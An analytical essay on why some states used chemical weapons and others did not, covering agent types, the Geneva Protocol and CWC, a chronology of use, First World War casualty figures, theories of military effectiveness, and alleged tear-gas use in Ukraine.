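# Why some states used chemical weapons and others did not: a test of technological inevitability

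## Chemical weapons and the question of inevitability

A chemical weapon is a toxic chemical, together with the munition that carries it, used to kill, injure or incapacitate by poisoning. Armies first used such weapons on a large scale in the First World War, when gas caused about a million casualties, some 90,000 of them fatal. Many states have made or bought chemical weapons since then, but most of the armies that could have used them in battle never did.

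That record makes gas a good test of the inevitability claim, the common belief that once a weapon is possible and useful, competition will force states to adopt and use it. If the claim held without qualification, gas should by now be as ordinary as the tank, which also came out of the First World War.

### Agents and protection

*What is a Chemical Weapon?*, published by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the present treaty ban, groups agents in the usual way, by what they do to the body. Choking agents such as chlorine and phosgene attack the lungs, whose air sacs fill with fluid until the victim in effect drowns. Mustard agents are oily poisons that blister the skin and burn the eyes and airways. They injure many people, often blinding them, but kill only a small share. Blood agents such as hydrogen cyanide stop the body's cells from using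 oxygen.

Nerve agents include tabun, sarin, VX and the Novichok group. They block an enzyme that the nervous system needs to switch off its signals, so muscles and glands become overactive, the muscles then fail, and breathing stops. Riot-control agents such as CS tear gas are much less harmful. They sting the eyes, throat and skin, and the effect fades soon after exposure ends.

A commander also cares how long an agent stays where it lands. Sarin clears fairly quickly, but mustard agent and VX contaminate ground for hours or days, which hinders anyone who needs to cross it, including the army that fired them.

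A soldier needs a mask with a good filter and a tight seal to protect against agents that work through the lungs and eyes. Mustard agent and the nerve agents can also enter through the skin, so the soldier also needs a protective suit and enough drill to put everything on in time. Modern armoured vehicles keep most agents out with their hatches closed. Governments can partly protect civilians too. Britain, for example, gave its population gas masks in the Second World War, as the historian Bret Devereaux notes in *Collections*, an essay on his blog ACOUP about why leading armies gave up gas.

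### The two treaties

The 1925 Geneva Protocol bans the use of chemical weapons in war but not their production or storage. In *The 1925 Geneva Protocol*, the disarmament researcher Zanders (2026) points out that the parties bound themselves only towards each other. A state that suffered a gas attack could therefore respond with gas, and no party owed restraint to an enemy outside the treaty, such as a colony or a rebel force. Many governments stated this in formal reservations when they joined. For decades, the Protocol in effect banned only first use against other parties. It had 146 parties in April 2025, most of which have withdrawn their reservations, and most lawyers now think its ban binds every state.

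The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), signed in 1993 and in force since 1997, goes much further. Its parties may not develop, make, hold or use chemical weapons "under any circumstances", even in retaliation for a chemical attack. They must declare and destroy any they have, and admit inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW).

The CWC defines a chemical weapon by purpose. Any toxic chemical counts unless its owner holds it for a permitted purpose, such as industry or medicine, and in an amount that fits that purpose. Carnegie Council's *The Rise and Fall (and Rise) of Chemical Weapons* (2018), a short history from an institute for ethics in international affairs, wrongly describes chlorine as outside the ban because it has many civilian uses. A factory may keep chlorine for those uses, but chlorine in a bomb is a chemical weapon. The CWC likewise allows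 police to use tear gas but bans it as a method of warfare.

Routine inspections cover less than the CWC bans, because inspectors work from lists of known agents and their ingredients. A member that suspects another of cheating can demand a short-notice inspection of any site, but Tucker's *The Future of Chemical Weapons* notes that no member did so in the treaty's first dozen years. Even so, the CWC had 193 parties in December 2025, and *Chemical weapons and security threats*, a review by the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, reports that the destruction of all declared stockpiles was completed in 2023. Egypt and North Korea never joined, and Israel signed without ratifying.

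### A short chronology

- 1915: On 22 April German troops at Ypres, in Belgium, released 150 tons of chlorine towards French trenches, and the other major combatants soon took up gas themselves.
- 1925: Governments signed the Geneva Protocol.
- 1935–36: Italy dropped mustard bombs on Ethiopian soldiers and villagers, many of them barefoot, and the League of Nations took no action over the gas.
- 1937–45: Japan used mustard and other agents in China, where, by the Carnegie Council's figures, they killed at least 2,000 people and injured 35,000.
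- 1939–45: Both sides in the Second World War made tens of thousands of tons of chemical weapons, yet gas stayed almost entirely off the battlefields of Europe, even as Germany murdered Jews with it in the death camps.
- 1963–67: Egypt used phosgene, mustard agent and reportedly nerve agents against royalist forces in Yemen.
- 1983–88: Iraq used mustard agent and then nerve agents against Iran, and in 1988 killed up to 5,000 people in the Kurdish town of Halabja.
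- 1995: The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released sarin in the Tokyo subway.
- 1997: The CWC came into force.
- 2013: Syrian government forces killed more than 1,000 people with sarin in East Ghouta, a suburb of Damascus, after which Syria joined the CWC and, as Koblentz (2026), in *Chemical Security Is National Security*, recounts, President Bashar al-Assad went on using chemical weapons.
- 2017: North Korea killed Kim Jong Nam, its leader's half-brother, with VX at Kuala Lumpur airport.
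- 2018: A Novichok agent nearly killed the former spy Sergei Skripal in England, an attack that most governments and analysts blame on Russia.
- 2024: Ukraine and the United States accused Russia of using chemical agents at the front, and the Sudanese army allegedly used chemical weapons in its civil war, for which the United States imposed sanctions in 2025.
- 2026: Five European countries accused Russia of having killed the jailed opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a chemical weapon.

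The evidence for the recent entries varies in strength, and Syria is the best documented. The Arms Control Association's *The OPCW Is More Necessary Than Ever* records that OPCW fact-finders confirmed repeated use there and that a joint OPCW–UN team attributed four cases to Assad's forces. More has come to light since Assad fell in December 2024. In August 2026, OPCW teams verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs from his undeclared stocks, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026).

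Tests have established the presence of CS, a tear gas, on the battlefield in Ukraine, but who used it is disputed. OPCW (2024) reported that two laboratories had independently found CS in a grenade and in soil from a Ukrainian trench. Two years later, a Ukrainian investigation, with OPCW help, became the first to link a CS attack to Russian troops. Meduza's *Ukrainian investigation finds Russia used tear gas against Ukrainian troops, AP reports* (2026) says Ukraine counts about 14,000 similar incidents, 3,000 of which left soldiers needing medical care. *Ukraine's own probe blames Russian troops for a 2024 tear-gas attack* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that 35 countries and the EU welcomed the investigation's report, while Russia's envoy said it rested on a fabricated social media post. Using tear gas in a trench is much less serious than using sarin in a suburb, but the CWC forbids both. *Former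 investigators have 'every reason to believe' chemical weapons were used* (Harding, 2026) quotes former investigators who consider the case over a 2024 attack at Sudan's al-Jaili oil refinery very strong but circumstantial.

### Four claims about inevitability

People who call a weapon inevitable tend to conflate four claims: that someone can make it, that the ability to make it persists, that states adopt it, and that states use it. Each claim could be true even if the next were false, and "inevitable" means something different in each.

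The invention of chemical weapons was inevitable only if any country with a modern chemical industry would eventually discover them, whatever it was looking for. Nerve agents fit that description fairly well. Tucker recounts how Gerhard Schrader, a chemist at the German firm I. G. Farben, discovered the first one by accident in 1936 while working on pesticides. In the early 1950s, chemists at a British company who were also looking for a pesticide found the first of the family that includes VX. But the gap between one country's discovery and another's can be long. The Allies did not discover nerve agents independently during the war, although German intelligence assumed they had.

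Persistence means the survival of the knowledge, materials and ability to make the weapon. It would be inevitable if no treaty, inspectorate or programme of destruction could take that ability away. René Viviani, a French delegate to the League of Nations, came close to saying so in 1920, when he argued that preventing the manufacture of gas would be even harder than preventing the manufacture of guns. Someone who agrees with Viviani can still favour scrapping every shell, because that would eliminate the existing arsenal even if the ability to rebuild it remained.

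Adoption is a state's decision to acquire a weapon and build it into its forces and plans. If adoption is inevitable, every state with the means and a dangerous rival will take this step, and a state that backs out will suffer for it until it changes its mind. In practice, states have both acquired chemical weapons and given them up. Nearly twenty states held them in the 1980s. By about 2009, the number had fallen to half a dozen by Tucker's count, and the two largest owners, the United States and Russia, were destroying their stocks. A defender of inevitability can answer that states drop a weapon only once it has stopped being useful. That may be true, but the claim then depends on showing how useful gas was, to whom, and compared with what.

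Imprecision is most harmful in the claim that a weapon's use is inevitable, because the claim has a weak form and a strong one. The weak form is that someone will eventually use any weapon that exists, and the history of gas supports it. The strong form is that any state with the weapon will use it once a war becomes desperate enough. The Second World War counts heavily against the strong form, since several governments fought for their survival with full chemical depots and did not use them. Evidence for the weak form does not establish the strong one, which is the one a general or minister needs to know about when deciding what to build.

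### When use is attractive

A simple model can help explain why some states used gas and others did not. A state finds gas attractive when its advantage over the best conventional alternative outweighs the combined burden of the cost of acquiring it, the expected retaliation and the political damage.

The gain here is relative military value, meaning what gas adds over the best thing the same army could have done instead. If ordinary artillery would have cleared a trench just as well, using gas has almost no relative military value, however many defenders it kills. The same attack may be much more valuable to an army with few shells and poor gunners. Acquisition costs matter most before a state adopts the weapon. Once it has a stockpile, that money is already spent, and the decision to use gas depends on the other terms. Expected retaliation depends on how likely the enemy is to hit back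 and how much it would hurt. Political damage includes lost allies, sanctions and disgust at home. In Devereaux's reading of Syria, these terms favored gas because Assad's air force was choosing between gas and crude barrels of explosive and scrap, and Assad was already so isolated that more outrage would do him little harm.

This comparison is only an aid to thought. Nobody has measured the gains and drawbacks in a common unit, and leaders act on guesses about them that can be badly wrong, as the German guess about Allied nerve agents was. It is also too easy to fit the comparison to any outcome after the fact, by inferring the size of the gains and drawbacks from whether an army used gas. It explains something only where there is separate evidence for them, such as casualty returns, war plans or cabinet minutes. It also treats moral objection as one more drawback to weigh, although for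 some leaders and officers the objection may have kept gas from being considered at all.

Scholars disagree about why some armies did not use chemical weapons. Some hold that these armies and their societies thought gas was wrong, while others, including Devereaux, hold that gas was of little use to the armies.

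## How gas compares with explosives on the battlefield

A small drop of VX on bare skin can kill an adult, yet military staffs have generally thought gas no better than ordinary shells, and often worse. However toxic a poison is, an army still has to get it into the bodies of people who are outdoors, spread out and trying not to breathe it.

### Why a deadly poison can be a mediocre weapon

Gas thins out as it spreads, and anyone who takes in less than a harmful dose can keep fighting. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson (1990), in *Chemical Weapons and Anti-Chemical Protection*, pointed out that a badly planned attack may therefore injure nobody, whereas a single exploding shell endangers anyone near it. Wind, temperature and terrain can change the amount of gas an attacker needs by a factor of ten or more.

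To be fairly sure of an effect, armies had to fire enormous quantities of gas. *Understanding chemical warfare in the First World War* (Jones, 2015) describes the night of 12 July 1917, when German gunners first used mustard agent, firing 50,000 shells of it into the ruins of Ypres. The bombardment sent 2,143 British soldiers to medical stations, and 95 of them died, which works out to more than 500 shells for each death.

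The earlier attacks, which released gas from cylinders, depended on the wind. Before the first chlorine attack in 1915, the Germans waited two weeks for a wind that never came, moved some 6,000 cylinders to another part of the front and then postponed twice more. The British had the same trouble at Loos that September. More than 2,500 of their own men went to hospital as gas cases, though Jones says two-thirds were more terrified than badly injured. The gas killed seven British soldiers and, as far as anyone reported, no Germans. On the Eastern Front, a German attack once gassed 1,450 of the attackers' own men and killed 138. Gas shells, which came into favour in 1916, depended less on the wind, but gunners had to fire a great many to have much effect on men in good masks.

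An attacker also has to cross the ground it has just poisoned. German infantry advanced cautiously behind the first chlorine cloud for fear of breathing it themselves. Mustard agent is worse because it lingers, and Devereaux argues on ACOUP that this makes it a hindrance to any army that hopes to win by moving fast. Mustard suits a retreating army much better. When the Allies pushed the Germans back in the autumn of 1918, the British were taking up to 4,000 casualties a week from mustard agent.

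Storing gas also causes problems. At Ypres, shellfire hit some of the cylinders before the attack began, and the escaping gas killed three German soldiers and injured 50. Most nerve agents are expensive and spoil in storage. Mustard agent keeps well, but an army needs far more of it. High explosive is cheaper than either, and easier to make and store.

### Protection

Meselson's main argument is that once the enemy has protective equipment and knows how to use it, the same guns and aircraft would do more harm delivering explosives than gas. He grants that against unprotected soldiers, gas can often cause as many casualties as the same weight of explosive shells, or more. It can do much better than explosives against men in foxholes, who are safe from most fragments but still have to breathe. But a well-fitted mask and a full protective suit make a soldier almost entirely safe from every known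 agent, and no clothing gives comparable protection against blast, fragments or fire. Explosives can also wreck vehicles and artillery that gas leaves intact.

Protective equipment is also cheap. In 2020 Devereaux priced a modern American mask with filters at about $270 and a suit at about $200, when a soldier's rifle cost around $700. Some armies cannot afford the equipment or train their soldiers to use it, and they remain vulnerable to gas.

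If Meselson is right, gas should be used mainly against forces without masks. In every case he knew of, from Ypres through Ethiopia, China and Yemen to the Iran-Iraq war, the forces attacked with gas lacked masks at first. Nearly all modern armies issue masks, while only a few have acquired chemical weapons. This is good evidence for his view, but the attackers may have chosen those victims because most of them also had no gas with which to retaliate.

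Meselson extends the argument to cities. Because British civilians had masks, both British and German experts concluded that gas would cause fewer casualties in London than an equal weight of bombs. Hermann Ochsner, who had commanded Germany's chemical troops, wrote in 1949 that gas in the V-1 and V-2 missiles would have done less harm than the explosive they carried. But where civilians have no masks, nerve agent used in a populated area could kill far more civilians than soldiers.

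### Counting the casualties of the First World War

The usual totals for the First World War are about 1.3 million gas casualties and 91,000 deaths. *Chemical Warfare and Medical Response During World War I* (Fitzgerald, 2008) gives more than 1.3 million casualties and about 90,000 deaths. In an exchange of letters in the *New York Review of Books*, Van der Kloot put the deaths at 90,198 and Sparrow put them at more than 91,000.

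Some totals are much lower. *Gas Warfare* (Faith, 2016) reproduces the historian L. F. Haber's count of 496,000 killed and wounded: 186,000 British, 130,000 French, 107,000 German and 73,000 American. Haber's total is lower mainly because it covers only these four countries, the ones with dependable records, and leaves out Italy, Austria-Hungary and, above all, Russia.

The commonly cited total of gas casualties includes some 475,000 Russians, a very uncertain number. Zalewska (2021), in *Countless and Uncountable (?) Victims of Chemical Weapons, May 1915*, cites an estimate published in Moscow in 1939 of only 65,000 for 1915 and 1916. She finds that later writers repeated one another's figures without checking Russian records against German ones. But she suspects that many victims in the east were never counted, and she does not conclude that the true number was small.

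By almost all of these figures, gas caused a small part of the war's losses. Meselson attributes about 3% of the 15 million casualties on the Western Front to gas. That is 450,000 people, which is close to Haber's total. The war killed 9 to 10 million people, so 90,000 gas deaths would be about 1% of the dead. Jones gives a figure of 18,000 gas deaths, without a source. Zalewska found works that attribute between 4% and 7.7% of all the war's deaths to gas, but that would mean several hundred thousand dead, which doesn't match any of the totals above.

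Gas killed a smaller share of its victims as protection improved. The French and Algerian troops had no masks in the first chlorine attack, and Fitzgerald reports that more than 1,000 died and about 4,000 were wounded, or roughly one death in every five casualties. Jones estimates 800 to 1,400 deaths and dismisses the often-repeated figure of 5,000 as Allied propaganda. Over the next month, the Germans made nine more chlorine attacks near Ypres against British soldiers who held wet pads over their mouths, and gained only a few short lengths of trench. By early 1917, every British soldier at the front had a mask with a box filter.

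The mustard bombardment of that July killed about 4% of its casualties, down from one in five. Masks explain only part of the drop, because mustard agent is less deadly than chlorine. But mustard brought the number of casualties back up. It burned skin that masks left bare, and its effects took hours to appear, so men did not realise they were in danger. According to Meselson, most British and American mustard casualties had either failed to put on their masks or taken them off too soon.

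### Deaths per casualty

Dividing deaths by casualties gives a rough measure of how deadly a weapon is to the people it hits. By the commonly cited figures, gas killed 91,000 of its 1.3 million casualties, or 7%.

Gas is best compared with other weapons within one army, because its doctors counted everyone in roughly the same way. American records list 70,552 men who reached hospital with gas injuries, of whom 1,221 died there, and an estimated 200 more who died of gas on the battlefield. The figures for all other weapons can be calculated from the same records.

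| | Casualties | Deaths | Share who died |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas, all armies (common figures) | 1,300,000 | 91,000 | 7% |
| Gas, American army | about 70,800 | about 1,400 | 2% |
| All other weapons, American army | about 187,600 | about 46,500 | 25% |

An American hit by a bullet or shell was thus about twelve times as likely to die as one injured by gas. A 1926 Army Medical Department study concluded that most of the men recorded as gas casualties had been malingering. But even if only a third of the cases were real, gas would have killed just 6% of the men it injured, a quarter of the figure for other weapons.

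Overall, 7% of gas casualties died, but the rate differed greatly between armies. Van der Kloot says that 62% of the dead were Russian, which would be about 56,000 people. That is 12% of the 475,000 Russian casualties, compared with about 4% for all other armies combined. Russia was slow to get good masks to its troops, so the difference is consistent with Meselson's argument, but the Russian numbers are too unreliable to be strong evidence.

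A weapon with a low death rate can still be useful, because a man in hospital is out of the fighting and also occupies doctors, orderlies and transport. At one point in 1918 the British had about 30,000 men in hospital with mustard injuries, and gas accounted for nearly a third of the wounded in American hospitals. After the first mustard bombardment of Ypres, which killed few men, the Germans reported that the British guns were almost silent for two days. The death rate does not measure these effects, the fear that sent many unhurt men to the rear, or the effect of gas on soldiers whose masks worked perfectly.

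### The burden of masks and suits

From 1916, gunners on both sides increasingly used gas to keep the enemy in masks for hours at a time. The masks were hot and made it hard to see or be heard. One British officer complained that the mask left him feeling "only half a man", and Fitzgerald notes that the wounded were harder to treat when they and their stretcher-bearers had to wear masks. A German commander at Arras in 1917 reported that his men's masks protected them completely, but that wearing them for hours had considerably reduced the men's fighting power. His horses fared worse, and the supply of ammunition faltered.

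Modern gear is better, but heat is a new problem. According to Meselson, adding the full American protective outfit to ordinary battle dress is like raising the air temperature by 10 degrees Fahrenheit. In hot weather, soldiers in suits may collapse unless they avoid hard work, rest often or open the suit. The heat hardly matters in cool weather, and tank crews can breathe cooled, filtered air.

Experiments provide limited evidence that gas greatly slows an army by forcing troops to wear protective gear. In field exercises in mild or cool weather, units with basic training carried out their missions about as well in the gear as without it, even over several days. Units that were badly trained, or that worked hard on foot in the heat, did much worse. Computer models have tended to predict more disruption than the exercises showed. A large 1975 study for the US Defense Department reported that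 no troop test or field experiment supported the severe losses of effectiveness its own model had predicted.

Even where gas slows the enemy, the attacker takes risks to deliver it. Meselson gives the example of the Bigeye, a nerve agent bomb that the United States developed partly to slow the repair of bombed runways by forcing repair crews to wear protective suits. The air force would have had to risk expensive aircraft and their crews over heavily defended airfields to deliver it. The enemy could have made up the lost time with extra labourers and bulldozers, since it would have had plenty of both on its own territory.

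### The case that gas was useful

Some scholars and soldiers think such comparisons underrate gas. Richard Price, a political scientist who has written a history of the chemical weapons taboo, argues that gas had useful effects, so uselessness alone cannot explain why armies refrained from using it. Charles Foulkes, who commanded Britain's gas troops, believed that gas might have decided the war had it continued into 1919.

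The best evidence for the view that gas was useful is how much of it the armies used. They used about 4,000 tons in 1915 and 65,000 tons in 1918, by which time every army had masks. Half of all the shells the Germans fired in their offensives of spring and summer 1918 were gas. Commanders with so much at stake and a limited number of guns would hardly have given gas so much of their firepower if they had thought it worthless. Gas silenced enemy artillery and wore down troops in deep trenches. At Caporetto, on the Italian front, the Germans saturated low-lying positions with gas in October 1917 and then advanced much further than they had at Ypres. It is also unfair to dismiss gas because it did not win the war, since no other new weapon won it either. Tanks are still considered useful, even though only six of the 414 that the British sent into battle at Amiens on 8 August 1918 were in action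 four days later.

The sceptics also disagree about how gas compares with explosives. Devereaux says the artillery figures from the war clearly favour a ton of high explosive over a ton of mustard agent. Meselson, whose argument Devereaux takes up, is more careful. He finds that gas and explosive shells caused about the same number of casualties per shell in 1917 and 1918, and that American records, which may be unreliable, put gas well ahead.

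Meselson objects that these casualties did little to decide battles, because gas mostly hurt men who were sitting still in trenches. When infantry attacked across open ground, defenders stopped them with machine guns and explosive shells, since men in masks could keep advancing through gas and mustard agent took hours to disable anyone. Germany alone had mustard agent for about a year, and Meselson sees no evident effect on the course of the fighting. He also cites the British official history, which concluded that gas "made war uncomfortable, to no purpose". That verdict is somewhat suspect because it appeared in 1947, after a second world war in which hardly any gas was used in Europe, and its author had rated gas more highly in earlier volumes.

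The evidence suggests that gas was a middling weapon rather than a useless one. It was roughly as good as explosives against a static enemy, and sometimes better, but worse against a well-protected army on the move. Price is right that poor performance cannot explain restraint on its own, because armies keep many middling weapons and use them when they suit. But a weapon that offers only a small gain is easier to give up. Gas could rarely win battles that explosives could not, so a much weaker fear or taboo may have been enough to keep it out of use than a decisive weapon would have required.

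## Money, training and political control of the army

Whether a middling weapon like gas is worth using depends on the army's alternatives. Guided bombs, plentiful artillery and skilled infantry give an army several good ways to take a trench. An army that lacks them may have no good way, and it often fights enemies who cannot protect themselves against gas. Devereaux uses this difference to explain why the strongest armies gave up gas while some weaker ones kept using it.

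### The modern system

Devereaux starts from the work of the political scientist Stephen Biddle, whose book *Military Power* (2004) examines how armies survive on a battlefield where guns can destroy almost anything in the open. Late in the First World War, some armies solved this problem by changing how they fought. Their soldiers spread out, used available cover, and moved in small groups while others fired to suppress the enemy. Infantry and artillery, and later tanks and aircraft, worked together to make up for one another's weaknesses. Biddle calls this way of fighting the modern system.

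The modern system depends more on people than on machines. A company under fire cannot wait for headquarters to choose a ditch for each squad, so lieutenants and sergeants must decide for themselves, and they need long training to do it well. Devereaux writes on ACOUP that "you cannot buy the modern system, you must train it". His example is Iraq, which had plenty of tanks in 1991 but, by his figures, suffered more than 25,000 dead, while the American-led coalition suffered 292.

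Devereaux stretches Biddle's term, as he admits, to include armoured offensives that try to move faster than the defender can react. He calls an army that cannot fight this way a static-system army. It digs in, holds fixed positions and besieges towns because it can do little else.

The value of gas then depends on who is fighting whom. Gas is of little use between two modern-system armies because the soldiers have masks and suits, the targets are scattered, and poisoned ground slows the attacker's own advance. A modern-system army facing a static-system one has little need of gas because its ordinary weapons already work well. Devereaux points to the Iraqi city of Fallujah, which American, British and Iraqi troops cleared in less than two months in 2004, whereas the fighting for Aleppo in Syria lasted four years. Gas is much more useful when two static-system armies meet, because the targets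 stay in place, few of them have masks, and the attacker has no other quick way to break a siege.

Devereaux thinks that wars between static-system armies and terror attacks account for most chemical weapons use. Italy's use of gas in Ethiopia and Japan's in China fit less well, because both had much stronger armies than their opponents. Devereaux could answer that neither army had mastered the modern system, and that may be right. But the cases show that an army may use gas for a modest gain when its victims can neither protect themselves nor retaliate.

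### Lack of equipment

Devereaux gives three reasons why an army might be limited to the static system, and the most obvious is that it cannot afford the equipment. Fast offensives need vehicles for the infantry, guns and supplies, or the leading tanks will outrun them. Small units that make their own decisions also need radios. An army without this equipment may break through an enemy line but be unable to exploit the gap. It probably also lacks guided weapons that could hit a bunker directly, which makes gas more attractive.

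The same poverty can leave a state's soldiers without protection. Devereaux estimates that a full set of protective gear costs $500 to $600 at 2020 prices, so equipping 100,000 soldiers would cost $50 million to $60 million. Suppose a rich army of that size spends $200,000 a year per soldier and a poor one spends $3,000. These budgets are illustrative, though the US Army spends well above the higher figure.

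| | Rich army | Poor army |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly budget for 100,000 soldiers | $20 billion | $300 million |
| One set of gear each | $50–60 million | $50–60 million |
| Share of a year's budget | 0.25–0.3% | 17–20% |
| Ten sets of gear each | $500–600 million | $500–600 million |
| Share of a year's budget | 2.5–3% | 167–200% |

One set of protective gear per soldier costs the rich army about a day's spending and the poor army more than two months' spending. The rows for ten sets reflect an objection from a reader of Devereaux's essay, who wrote that an army under chemical attack has to replace the gear every 3 to 24 hours. At that rate, ten sets would last at most ten days. Counting ten sets for every soldier overstates the cost for a whole army, since soldiers whom the gas never reaches can keep their suits, and a mask mostly needs new filters. Still, the need to replace gear shows why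 a poor army might cope with one gas attack but not with a month of them.

The poor army could still buy masks. At Devereaux's price, masks alone would cost it $27 million, or 9% of one year's budget, and because masks keep for years, it could spread the purchase. In peacetime it will probably buy rifles first, but once it expects gas, it has good reason to buy masks. Poverty therefore leaves soldiers most exposed at the start of a chemical war, which fits Meselson's finding that the victims of gas usually lacked masks at first.

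### Lack of training

An army can have good equipment and still be static because its soldiers do not know how to use it. Soldiers need practice to advance in small groups under covering fire and to call for artillery at the right moment. Devereaux adds that illiteracy makes this training harder. Officers tend to keep raw conscripts close together, where they can control them, or leave them in trenches, and both habits make the men easier targets for gas. A commander who doubts that his infantry can attack properly also has more reason to want a weapon that can strike the enemy from a distance.

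Untrained soldiers benefit less from protective gear too, because using it means recognising an attack, putting on masks and suits quickly, and keeping them on for as long as the danger lasts. The army also has to get the right sizes and spare filters to the right trench. Devereaux remarks that a modern-system army is used to looking after fiddly equipment, while a badly organised one struggles with it.

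Still, a soldier can learn to use a mask much faster than an officer can learn to run a mobile battle. The exercises Meselson reviewed suggest that basic training is enough, at least in cool weather. In the First World War, every British soldier at the front had a good mask by early 1917, although the army was still stuck in its trenches and had not yet learned to fight by the modern system. Devereaux's categories don't account for this case. A static-system army that takes gas defence seriously can become fairly hard to gas long before it masters the modern system, and this reduces the attacker's advantage.

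### Coup-proofing

Some rulers deliberately keep their armies unskilled, because an officer who can move a battalion on his own judgement could also use it in a coup. Coup-proofing means keeping officers too weak or divided to seize power. In *The Dictator's Army* (2015), the political scientist Caitlin Talmadge describes how such rulers promote officers for loyalty, limit realistic training, keep decisions at the top and stop officers from sharing information with one another.

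Each of these measures takes away something the modern system needs. If a captain has to ask the capital for permission to change his route, the enemy will usually have moved before the answer comes. Devereaux concludes that coup-proofing makes the modern system practically impossible. He adds that not every authoritarian government has to coup-proof this way, and he counts China's army among those that use the modern system.

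Coup-proofing probably weakens chemical defence as well. When gas is used, a sergeant has to order masks on at once, and a unit under attack has to warn its neighbours. Officers who fear punishment for acting without orders may do these things too late or not at all. A ruler may also give the best masks and suits to the palace guard units and leave ordinary conscripts with old gear or none. These are inferences from how coup-proofed armies work, since there is little direct evidence about their gas casualties.

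Gas can appeal to a ruler who distrusts the army, because a few trusted artillery or air force units can deliver it under central control, without relying on the infantry's initiative. The best-known example is Saddam Hussein's Iraq, which turned to gas after its attempt at a war of manoeuvre against Iran failed. But using gas also means giving someone access to it, and such a ruler may prefer to keep it locked away from officers who could turn it on the government.

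An oil-rich state can buy tanks and masks within a few years and hire foreign instructors to train its troops, but it cannot get independent-minded officers unless the ruler accepts the risk that they will plot. A rich army may therefore stay static for decades, and gas may be one of the few weapons it can use without reform.

### Adoption-capacity theory

The political scientist Michael Horowitz offers a more general explanation, which he calls adoption-capacity theory. In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), he argues that whether an armed force adopts a new way of fighting depends on how much it costs and how far the force has to reorganise to use it. The cost is lower where civilian industry already makes much of what the military needs. Reorganisation is hardest for old institutions that have a fixed idea of their purpose and rarely experiment.

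His examples show how the two requirements combine. Aircraft carriers require a lot of money and years of reorganisation, so few navies have operated them well. Nuclear weapons are enormously expensive but require less change to existing forces, so a government's wealth and industry matter most. Suicide bombing costs very little but goes against the habits of established militant groups, and younger groups adopted it more readily.

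A country with a chemical industry can start a chemical weapons programme cheaply because it already has much of the plant and many of the experts. Using the weapons well is harder, because the army has to train special troops, study the weather, coordinate gas attacks with infantry movements and protect its own men. The British failed at this at Loos. If Horowitz's theory is right, many countries should own chemical weapons but only a few should use them skilfully.

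That prediction is fairly accurate about ownership. Nearly twenty states held chemical weapons in the 1980s, about twice as many as have ever built nuclear weapons. The theory also fits the case of gas masks, which nearly all modern armies adopted because they are cheap and require only modest changes in training.

Horowitz's adoption-capacity theory does much worse at explaining which states kept chemical weapons and which used them. The United States had more money and organisational skill than almost any other state and gave them up, while most of the governments that have used gas since 1945 had mediocre armies. The theory mainly concerns whether a state can adopt an innovation that others have shown to be valuable, so it explains little about a weapon whose value is in doubt.

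Skill makes an army's gas shells more effective, but it improves the army's use of ordinary shells, tanks and aircraft even more, so the relative military value of gas falls as the army improves. An unskilled army uses gas badly, but a clumsy attack may still work against men without masks. Horowitz's theory is therefore a good guide to which states could acquire chemical weapons, but Devereaux's comparison with the alternatives is a better guide to which states would want to use them.

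### Tear gas in Ukraine

Russia's war in Ukraine is a difficult test for Devereaux's argument, which he published two years before the full-scale invasion of 2022. Two large armies have fought for years along fairly stable lines, with many soldiers in trenches and dugouts, the conditions in which gas was most effective in the First World War. Neither side has used lethal gas on a large scale, but there is good evidence of tear gas use.

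The best-documented attack took place on 20 September 2024 near the village of Illinka, in the Dnipropetrovsk region. According to OPCW (2024), five Ukrainian border guards at an observation post heard a drone approach and then something hit the ground. About ten minutes later one of them went to look, found a grenade in the trench and noticed a pungent smell. His eyes watered for about five minutes, and his nose stayed blocked for about twenty. Two laboratories later found CS in that grenade.

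The OPCW checked how Ukrainian officials had collected and stored the samples and was satisfied. It did not name a culprit, and SpaceWar reported that the OPCW stressed it had not tried to trace the source of the chemical. OPCW (2025) describes a second report, which covered three more alleged attacks in October 2024, two of them also near Illinka. A third report followed that June.

Ukraine published its own investigation of the September attack on 17 November 2026. *Ukraine Has Evidence of Russian Tear Gas Attacks. What Happens Next?* (2026), an article in the Ukrainian newsletter *Meanwhile in Ukraine*, sets out the findings. The investigators concluded that Russian forces had dropped a Russian-made RG-Vo grenade from a small commercial drone, relying partly on footage from a pro-Russian Telegram channel. The OPCW found that their methods met its standards, but it did not itself attribute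 the attack to Russia. Two days later, Ukrainian prosecutors named a Russian colonel as a suspect and alleged that troops under his orders had dropped at least seven such grenades in the area, though no court has tested that allegation.

The wider numbers all come from Ukraine. *Ukraine presents proof of Russian chemical warfare to international body* (Euromaidan Press, 2024) gives figures only for the National Guard, which recorded 113 cases in 2023 and 978 in the first half of 2024. Nationwide, Ukraine had counted at least 4,600 cases by November 2024, according to FDD (2024), a Washington think tank. Two years later the total had passed 14,000. If Ukraine counted in the same way throughout, the rate rose from about five cases a day before November 2024 to about thirteen a day afterwards. That is regular use, but on a small scale for a war in which Russia has often fired thousands of shells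 a day.

Ukraine and its allies say Russia uses chemical agents to drive soldiers out of cover. *Over 30 countries demand Russia stop using chemical agents* (Fenbert, 2026) describes Russian troops allegedly forcing Ukrainians out of shelters with gas grenades and then attacking them with conventional weapons. *Dozens of countries call on Russia to halt alleged use* (Dunya News, 2026), which carries a Reuters report, attributes the same account to Western intelligence. The Illinka attack is a poor example of this tactic because the nearest Russian troops were about 8 km away, across a dry river, and could not storm the trench. The grenade may have been meant to harass the guards or expose them to another drone.

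The evidence for chloropicrin, a choking agent from the First World War, is weaker. The United States, Britain and Ukraine have accused Russia of using it. The laboratories that examined the Illinka samples looked for all the chemicals on the CWC's lists, including chloropicrin, and reported only CS and related compounds. That is evidence against chloropicrin in this one grenade, but it doesn't show whether Russian troops used it elsewhere.

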